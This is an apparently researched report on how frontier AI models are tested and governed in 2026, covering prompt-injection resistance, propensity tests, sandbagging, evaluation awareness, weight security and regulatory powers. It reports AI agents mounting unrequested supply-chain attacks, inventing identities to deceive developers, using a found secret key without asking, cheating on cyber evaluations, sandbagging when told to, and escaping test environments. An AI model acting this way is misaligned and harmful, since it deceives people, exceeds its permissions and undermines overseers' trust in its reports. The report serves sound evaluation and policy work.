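Some developers measure the share of attacks that fail, which can make a model look more secure than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks in an internal test of *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads. But attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would give about an 88% chance of at least one success. Some tests therefore limit the number of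 attempts and count any success within that limit as a failure of the defence. Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, allowed 15 attempts per scenario and estimated that attackers would succeed within that limit 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Test results also depend on which layers of protection were in place. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that screen traffic in the real product, so the results probably understate the product's protection. Testing the whole product can also reveal weaknesses that no test of the model would find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. CAISI's team then combined them with a hijacking of the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time.

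### Propensity: what a model does unprompted

In a July 2026 UK AISI exercise, agents went after real targets in 10 of 122 runs. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions in those runs and attributed 17 to one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. It then turned the accident into its most revealing propensity test, which it ran on OpenAI's models.

The testers gave each model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Other language models simulated every response from the internet, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real person. The testers counted the runs in which the model completed a *supply-chain attack* without being asked to, which means inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on.

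GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The cyber classifiers meant to block this behaviour were off. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

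OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks earlier, gives a lower rate for the same kind of test: 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so the later figure may come from a revised version. Ruling out internet access more explicitly in the testers' instructions reduced Astra's attacks to 2 of 500 runs. The samples are large enough to give narrow confidence intervals, about 9% to 15% for the vaguer instructions and no more than 1.4% for the explicit ones.

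OpenAI's own test suggests that GPT-6 Astra stays within limits much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, while the UK AISI result suggests the opposite. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and placed a *honeypot*, a tempting but forbidden target, in the surrounding test system. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Both results can be right, because a model may have learned to leave the test system alone without learning to leave strangers' software alone. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero rate does not show that the model would respect every limit in real use.

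A broader method is to replay real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own engineers, had each model produce the next turn, and used an automated monitor to grade the results. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, a gap too large to be chance. In one flagged case, Astra found a service's secret key while debugging and used it to read messages without asking. The tasks were mostly ordinary engineering, and *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a review on the forum LessWrong, rejects inferring good alignment from counts on such mundane work. That objection is fair for claims about rare, extreme behaviour, but the counts still help a customer estimate how often an agent will misuse a password.

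### Human uplift: novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether a model helps beginners with hands-on biology. The concern is that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, so the researchers chose five laboratory tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

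A randomised trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Assessors judged their samples without knowing which group they were in. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

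The trial does not establish whether the models were useful. The ratio between the two completion rates has a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large hindrance and a large benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Partial progress was more informative. The group with the models did better at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

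An imprecise trial can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a similar trial for ransomware gave Larch the same range. The 1% chance of success with existing tools would rise to 2.6% at most, and the 40 attackers a year who get past the filter would add at most about £13 million in expected harm. This is below the company's £20 million limit, although the trial would not show whether Larch helps attackers at all.

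Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect, since models were outscoring experts on written biology questions. Hong and colleagues point out that novices often miss wrong answers that an expert can spot. When participants needed exact genetic sequences, the models often gave incorrect ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment.

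The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which make a real project harder. But it used models from mid-2025, and people have since had more practice with better ones. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and the results came out six months after the last session. Such delays make it hard for a trial with human participants to inform a release decision about the model it tested.

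### How a test can mislead

*Elicitation* means getting a model's best performance, and weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. UK AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens in its time-horizon estimates so that results stay comparable from year to year. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, so a test that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have understated its ability.

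A model could also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when told to. Nobody has shown it doing so unprompted in a capability test, but low scores are less reassuring once a model can sandbag undetected.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can distort results in either direction. A model may behave better than it would in real use because it expects to be graded, or it may attack targets it would otherwise leave alone because it thinks its surroundings are fake. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo had three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's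 alignment either way.

These percentages count only what a model writes in its reasoning. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention one without changing its behaviour. Clues that a model is being tested can also be hard to hide. UK AISI reported that an open-source agent it put in a sealed test environment in early 2026 identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was.

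The supply-chain results matter even though Astra correctly identified the targets as simulated, because a model that attacks only targets it classifies as simulated is still dangerous if it can misclassify a real one. In the July incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent inferred that the website it was using was probably real, yet still treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

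Faults in a task can raise or lower a score. The router error made Zero Energy easier than its designers intended, while Cooling Tower was harder than intended. Cooling Tower was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack that equipment.

A model may also have seen a test's answers in training, which testers call *contamination*. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks that exploit known vulnerabilities. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test, so memory did not explain its lead. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has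 started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen.

Finally, testers have to decide what counts as success. UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its cyber evaluations, meaning that it took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports cheating in 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. Suppose Larch makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed without cheating, 37 fail and 13 involve cheating. Its success rate is 50% if testers count the cheating runs as failures, 57% if they discard them and 63% if they count them as successes.

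The choice of scoring rule can matter far more for time horizons. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring. When a model solves nearly all the long tasks in a test, the estimate becomes an extrapolation, and reclassifying a few runs can change it greatly. The right rule depends on the purpose of the test. A measure of skill at the set task should not reward cheating, but an assessment of criminal misuse may need to count it, because criminals do not follow the rules of the exercise.

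### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

American guidance so far covers only part of testing before release. CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It still appears to be a draft. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software runs and scores, so it is easy to repeat and its results are easy to compare.

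NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into three groups: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. This order is sensible because, in the cheating example, a tester who had written down the objective first would know which of the three success rates to report. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and it expects to produce guidelines for other types of test. The draft is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff.

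*NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton University comment on the draft, calls for reliability to be an objective in its own right because accuracy alone is not enough. Two models might each answer 80% of questions correctly, but one might always fail the same fifth while the other fails a different fifth each day. A hospital could work around the first model's consistent failures, but it would not know when to distrust the second.

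According to NIST AI 800-3, a companion publication from February 2026, some common ways of calculating benchmark scores give invalid error margins. The publication proposes statistical models that in many cases measure the uncertainty more precisely, and tests them on 22 frontier AI models and three benchmarks.

Neither document gives full instructions for the tests that caused most concern in 2026. A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, does not cover safeguard testing. It also excludes evaluations of agents, on the grounds that they raise extra problems such as how to design the sealed environment, and refers readers to other guidance, including NIST's draft.

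### When a test finds nothing

If the testers report that Larch never took over the replica hospital network, they have learned only that one version of Larch failed with the tools, budget and tasks they used. To conclude that Larch lacks the ability, they must also assume that the test would probably have revealed the ability if Larch had it.

The strength of that premise makes a large difference. Suppose the company thinks, before testing, that there is a 50% chance Larch can carry out the attack. If a good test would reveal the ability 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5%. If poor elicitation means the test would reveal it only 60% of the time, the chance falls only to 29%. Repeating the test helps only if the misses are random. If a token cap is holding Larch back, a hundred more runs under the same cap will fail for the same reason.

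The company can check the premise by running the same set-up on a model it knows to be capable. UK AISI used a version of this idea in its work on sandbagging, a game in which it evaluated ten methods for detecting models that hide their abilities. The Zero Energy range now allows a similar check. Before any model had solved it, a failure could have meant that the range was impossible. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are now better evidence of a real limit, at least with those tools and that budget.

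Testers can also raise the token budget until extra tokens stop improving the score. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, so its score there was a lower bound on its ability. Testers can use partial progress to judge how close a model is to completing a task. If Larch stalls at the fourth of 32 steps with every tool available, the company has some margin for error, but a model that regularly reaches step 30 may need only a better prompt to finish. A second team with its own tools adds more than a second round by the first team, because it is less likely to have the same blind spots.

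Testing for propensity cannot be exhaustive, because nobody can list every situation in which a model might overstep. Testers can vary the settings, make them more realistic and compare them with real use. In OpenAI's replay of its engineers' work, an automated judge asked to pick out the real transcript chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. UK AISI stresses that its supply-chain test drew on failures already seen in earlier models, and says that finding new kinds of failure is still an open problem.

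A conclusion that a model can't do a task applies only to the version and tools tested. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in its first round of tests, but a model tested under the same name a few weeks later finished it in 3 of 10 runs.

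## Who tests, with what access, and who can stop a release

The powers to examine a model, publish a judgement on it and stop its release are separate, and hardly anyone outside the developer holds all three. A tester who discovers that Larch can take over a hospital network can tell the public only if they are free to publish, and the launch goes ahead unless somebody with authority over the release decides otherwise.

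| Who | See the model | Publish a judgement | Delay or forbid release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | Yes, on its own product | Yes |
| Hired auditor | What the contract allows | What the contract allows | No |
| Public institute | What the developer agrees to share | Usually, within the terms it has agreed | No |
| Regulator | What the law entitles it to demand | Usually, apart from trade secrets | Only if the law provides for it |

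OpenAI used its power as the developer to stop a release when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, one of its policy executives, cited the decision to MPs as evidence that the company takes safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. It is evidence of that, since holding back a finished product costs money. But the same people could have approved the release, and no outside tester could have overruled them.

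A hired auditor's freedom to publish is harder to judge from outside. On 30 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Byrne gave no details, and Burnham's reply did not address the redactions. A company may have good reason to remove the working details of an attack, but a reader can't tell whether a redaction removed those details or a criticism. A contract could list in advance what the company may cut and let the auditor state how much the company cut and why.

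Public institutes publish findings under their own names, but sometimes too late to affect a launch. UK AISI published its finding on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested supply-chain attacks more than three weeks after OpenAI released its system card, when customers already had the model.

### What each kind of access lets a tester conclude

A tester with only the public interface has the same access as any customer. That is enough to prove a fault, for example by finding one working jailbreak, but it is a poor way to establish that Larch is harmless. If Larch does not attack the replica hospital network, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the skill, refused, or was blocked by a filter.

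Testing a version with the safeguards removed helps to separate these explanations. If that version also fails despite good tools and a large budget, lack of skill becomes the more likely explanation. If it succeeds, the tester knows that hospitals depend on the safeguards for protection and can then test whether those safeguards can be broken.

*Reasoning traces* are the working text that a model writes before it answers. Developers often show customers only a summary of them. A tester with the full text might find a remark that the hospital looks fake, or a plan to fail on purpose, and would then give Larch's score less weight. Traces without such signs are weaker evidence, because a model can recognise a test without writing so.

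A tester who has the weights can alter the model as well as prompt it. Training a copy on examples of successful attacks may bring out an ability that no prompt revealed. It also shows what a thief could do with Larch, or what anyone could do after an open release. The tester can also look for traces of a backdoor in the model's internal calculations, though methods for reading them are still immature. Each extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft, so a company may insist that this work happen on its own machines.

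An auditor can learn from company documents how the company chose the results it shows. In the previous section, a Larch with a true success rate of 30% had a 38% chance of scoring below the company's limit in a single test. If the company runs the test five times and hands over only the lowest score, the chance rises to 91%. The log the auditor receives would be genuine, and only the records of the other four tests would show that the company had picked the lowest score.

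Whatever the level of access, the tester also has to know that the model being tested is the one the company will sell. A *cryptographic hash* of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any of them change, can confirm this. It does not cover the filter or the account checks, which the company can change on its servers after the test.

Australia's parliamentary committee on AI wants evaluators to work inside the companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities, according to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the law firm Piper Alderman's summary of the committee's final report. These evaluators could also monitor internal deployment, which a test shortly before launch would miss. But an evaluator who spends a year among a company's staff may come to share their view of which problems matter.

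### American testing, voluntary on paper

CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it signed three more in May 2026, for a total of five. All are voluntary, so they give the centre access to models but no say over release.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June was meant to add a regular procedure under which developers could share a model with the government up to 30 days before its wider release. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, an article from later that month, describes the process as voluntary and notes a clause saying that it would not become a licensing regime. The order also provided for a classified benchmark, so the public cannot check how a model scored.

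The government began influencing releases before that procedure existed. In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, and the company withdrew its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company that cannot check every user's nationality has little choice under such an order but to withdraw the model.

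About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, CNN). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes a memo in which Sam Altman told employees that this was not how the company wanted to release models in the long term. OpenAI executives pointed out that the voluntary framework in the June order had not yet been set up.

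Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected organisations access to models with strong hacking skills. In July, accounts differed on who decided which organisations got access. CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that both partner lists now needed government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Quartz (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the administration approves releases and said that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

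Both accounts may be accurate. A company can be legally free to refuse a request and still comply, particularly when the government making it has just used export controls against a rival. The administration narrowed a release without any law on AI testing. But a developer facing an informal request has no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal, and the public does not learn what the government found.

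The formal process may not change that. The administration reviewed a draft of its vetting framework with developers on 4 August but did not intend to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that only companies that chose to take part would know the details. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) says the review would cover only closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. That excludes open-weight models, whose release cannot be undone.

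On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence". It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord has no legal force, an auditor's access and freedom to publish would depend on the company's consent.

### How Britain lost and regained early access

UK AISI also depends on developers' consent. It had still tested more than 30 models by late April, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament from Britain's current AI minister. But the weakness of the arrangement was visible by 2024, when a Commons committee raised concerns about reports that developers had not provided some of the models they had promised at the Bletchley Park summit, according to Computer Weekly.

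UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had given only to American organisations. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Two days before the report, the companies had launched three models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.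 Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover these.

Politico relied on two unnamed sources, one of them a senior official. A British official also confirmed the story to Bloomberg, which strengthens the evidence. The White House and both companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report CNA published as *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

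Washington said the delay was meant to secure American systems before partners received the models. That makes sense for a model that can find unknown software flaws, since each new holder adds some risk until engineers have fixed those flaws. But Britain runs much of the same software, and making its testers wait also delays learning what to fix.

The dispute eased in October. The Indian Express reported that Narayan had announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, though he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is weak evidence that the dispute had eased, because the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that its way of working, which depends on early access, had been under threat. Narayan said that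 a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

In July, before the dispute, the Commons science committee cited the American restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a sign that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

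### Duties in law

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can carry out its own evaluation of a model, with access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that withholds access or does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

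The Commission does not approve models before launch, so a provider can release a model and face an investigation later. This works tolerably well when the model runs on the provider's own servers, but badly when its weights are open, because a recall order cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

Some American states have turned to auditors instead. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. An annual audit is a reasonable way to find out whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it works poorly for checking individual models because a developer may release several between audits.

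Australia plans to require frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models, with a new regulator to enforce the requirement. The government announced the plan on 10 November 2026, and it is not yet law.

### The case for statutory powers

Britain has no comparable law. Its regulators cannot test an AI system before release or block a release they consider too dangerous, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a September 2026 notice from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, had called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

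Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed proposal on frontier models in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to demand a model or halt its deployment. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

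The government has moved towards part of this. In September Narayan (2026) told the committee that ministers were considering "the full range of potential interventions". On 30 November Burnham adopted independent verification as one of four principles for an international agreement and suggested the experts might work inside the laboratories. For now, though, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the institute's evaluations as an offer to companies.

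The committee bases its case on the claim that goodwill cannot guarantee access. The September dispute supports this, but it also shows the limits of a British law. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are American or Chinese. Suppose that Larch's maker is American, that Britain requires it to hand over the model for testing, and that the US government forbids it to do so. The company could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market. That would keep Larch out of British offices, but a criminal abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital.

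British powers would therefore be more effective against an unwilling company than against an unwilling allied government. They would still give the company a reason to press its own government for permission, if its British sales were worth the trouble. Australia's committee suggests another route, which is to let companies that train models abroad meet its requirements through the international network of safety institutes. This avoids duplicate testing, but it means accepting the judgement of whichever institute has access. Byrne's committee wants ministers to publish their negotiating aims for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency within three months, including cooperation on model access.

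Legal compulsion might also damage the cooperation that testers now get from companies. A company can volunteer things that are hard to specify in a statute, such as an early checkpoint or time with the engineer who understands a strange result. If the same testers' findings could block a launch, the company might deal with them through lawyers and provide only what the law requires. Keeping the regulator separate from UK AISI reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the institute's evidence would still inform the limits the regulator enforces.

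Parliament could restrict how the regulator uses information that companies share. Australia's committee recommends a similar restriction for certain compulsory reports of possible unauthorised activity, under which regulators could not base penalties on the reports but could still investigate independently. Nobody yet has good evidence on how far cooperation would fall, since the European powers are only a few months old. Some developers at least say they want binding rules. In a November essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

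The committee also argues that companies should not be the only judges of their own products. Developers told MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has met them. OpenAI accepts much of this argument. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that the company has called for compulsory national rules, with independent assessments and criteria for when development should slow or stop. TechRadar also sees some self-interest in this position, because rich companies can absorb the cost of testing more easily than their challengers. A hypothetical £3 million evaluation would take 0.03% of revenue from a company with annual revenue of £10 billion, and 30% from one with £10 million.

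OpenAI wants the rules to concentrate on the largest AI companies, while the committee would apply them to "designated high-risk systems". A rule based on company size could miss a small firm that publishes a highly capable open-weight model, and open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. Basing the rule on capability would cover that firm but bring back the expense of testing. Public funding for the tests would ease that conflict, and governments already fund UK AISI and its American counterpart.

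The committee wants a power to delay or prohibit deployment because even a reliable finding protects nobody unless someone can act on it. Using that power would slow releases. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, point out that AI products never reach a final version, because developers keep updating them. If every update needed permission, a repair to Larch's filter would have to wait in the same queue as a dangerous new capability. The committee would require reassessment only after a material change in capabilities, safeguards or use. Somebody would have to define "material", and a company would have an interest in a narrow definition.

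Delaying a release can also hurt the people the delay is meant to protect. Lord Booth-Smith, a policy head at Anthropic, told MPs that Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. If a regulator had held it back for 30 days, defenders would have gone without those findings during that time. Whether such a delay makes defenders less safe depends on whether attackers already have a comparable tool. A regulator could reduce this risk by letting vetted defenders use a model while it delays the wider release.

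All these powers rely on a regulator that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. A weak test that finds nothing is only weak evidence of safety, and an official approval based on it would reassure customers far more than it should. The United States has the most direct legal authority over the leading developers. Yet the American centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

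Even UK AISI might struggle to do the testing for a compulsory system. It had tested about 30 models by April 2026, or roughly one a month since it was founded, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI launched three on a single day in September. If a regulator could properly assess two models a month and developers submitted three, 12 models would be waiting after a year and a new one would face a six-month queue.

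The law would have to specify what happens when the regulator misses its deadline. If the model may then go on sale, a developer can wait out the deadline, and an overloaded regulator stops few releases. If the model must stay off the market, a shortage of testers can keep a harmless product from the public for months. Parliament could apply the stricter rule only to models above a capability threshold, which would shorten the queue, but somebody would first have to test each model well enough to know whether it was above the threshold.

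## Access controls: protecting model weights and choosing who may use a model

A developer or regulator can let some people use Larch and refuse others, as long as the company keeps control of the weights. Account holders send text to Larch through the company's service and get text back, but someone with a copy of the weights can run Larch without that service.

| | Account on the company's service | Copy of the weights |
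|---|---|---|
| Using Larch | Within the company's filters and limits | Without limits, on any suitable chips |
| Changing Larch | Only in the ways the company offers | Any retraining, including to remove refusals |
| Watching for misuse | The company has logs | The company sees nothing |
| Withdrawing Larch | The company can close an account, remove a feature or shut the model down | The company can withdraw nothing |

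NIST's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways of losing control of a model. A thief who breaks in and copies the weights has gained *unauthorised access*, which stronger security helps prevent. A customer who jailbreaks the model is engaged in *unauthorised use*, because the company had given them access. Account checks and monitoring help counter this kind of misuse.

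A company that holds the weights can offer the same model to different users on different terms. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic sells Fable widely, with filters that block most biology research and high-risk cyber work such as writing attack code. An older or less specialised Claude model answers the blocked requests. Organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

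The company can also withdraw a model it hosts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the June export-control letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake, but the episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a model from a very large number of users.

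### Keeping the weights from thieves

A criminal gang might steal Larch to use it without filters, a rival might want to avoid the cost of training, and an intelligence service might want both. They could break in over the internet, steal an engineer's password, bribe the engineer, tamper with equipment before it reaches the data centre, or walk in and take a disk. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied these routes in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by a co-author's firm, Irregular, lists 38 distinct ways to attack.

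The RAND report also set out five security levels, which the field still uses. Each level describes the attackers a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | An attack on Larch |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A student tries passwords from an old leak |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | A gang emails a false login page to thousands of firms, including Larch's maker |
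| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A gang pays an engineer to copy the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers | An intelligence service puts the company on a long list of targets |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The service spends years on Larch alone and plants a flaw in a supplier's hardware |

The usual defences start with keeping fewer copies of the weights. Each laptop that holds them is another machine to protect, and *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' laptops. Developers can then give fewer staff access to the weights and require *two-party control*, under which no one can copy them without a colleague's approval. Some chips can keep the weights encrypted until they reach a protected part of the processor, so that even an administrator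 of the machine cannot read them.

Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of weights without blocking normal use, because the weights are much larger than the model's daily output. If Larch's weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in about 13 minutes. Ten million answers a day, at four kilobytes each, come to only 40 gigabytes. If the company caps outgoing traffic at 50 gigabytes a day, a thief who uses all 10 spare gigabytes needs 100 days, which gives the company a fair chance of noticing.

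A cap will not stop *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on Larch's answers, because Larch sells those answers. It also will not protect the know-how behind the model. RAND later extended the five levels to cover this know-how and found it much harder to contain than weights, since it is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

Outsiders have little evidence of how well developers do all this. Companies do not publish their security levels, so the speaker in *Security* could give only a personal estimate for the industry. Anthropic did say in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which tries to turn the top level, SL5, into requirements for data centres, is only in its first revision.

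Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* calls AI companies' cyber security "lacking, to put it mildly". That is an opinion, but the article describes two events that support it. Models in an isolated OpenAI test environment escaped and broke into Hugging Face, and another unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way onto the internet to post test results it had been told to keep private. Neither event involved stolen weights, but a gap that lets test results out may let weights out too, unless a separate limit on the volume of outgoing data stops them.

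The NIST draft advises developers to build a model that depends on secrecy only if they have sufficiently addressed the risk of theft, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rises. If a hostile state badly wants the model, the developer might have to wait for SL5 protections, which nobody has publicly shown to exist.

### Staff who use unreleased models

Account checks do not stop a malicious insider who has already passed them. Researchers who measure what a model can do often need a *helpful-only* version, which lacks the public version's refusals. Transformer's article warns that a malicious employee could use such a model for a cyber-attack or to help smuggle out the weights. A company cannot remove this risk by banning access to these models, because the tests described earlier in this report require somebody to have it.

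Staff can be required to sign out the helpful-only version of Larch, which doesn't refuse requests, as they would a dangerous tool. An engineer who needs it for the hospital test would get it for that project, on machines cut off from the internet, until a fixed date. Somebody outside the project would read the logs. The draft's advice on two-party control also applies here, though that control fails if both people are involved in the theft.

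The June directive used a cruder test. It barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nationality may affect whether a foreign state can pressure someone, but citizens also take bribes, and nationality is a poor guide to whether someone needs the model for their work.

Controls against insiders may also need to cover the model itself. In *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy group, asked NIST to count an AI model as a possible insider threat, because an agent working inside a company might drift from its task or collude with other agents to get round controls. If one engineer's agent can approve what another engineer's agent requests, an action could pass two-party control without any person reviewing it.

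California and New York require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but set no minimum standard for managing those risks. In California, developers submit their risk assessments privately to an emergency services office, where a single adviser reviews them.

### Choosing the users

Under *trusted access*, a company gives a capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out detailed rules for one such program.

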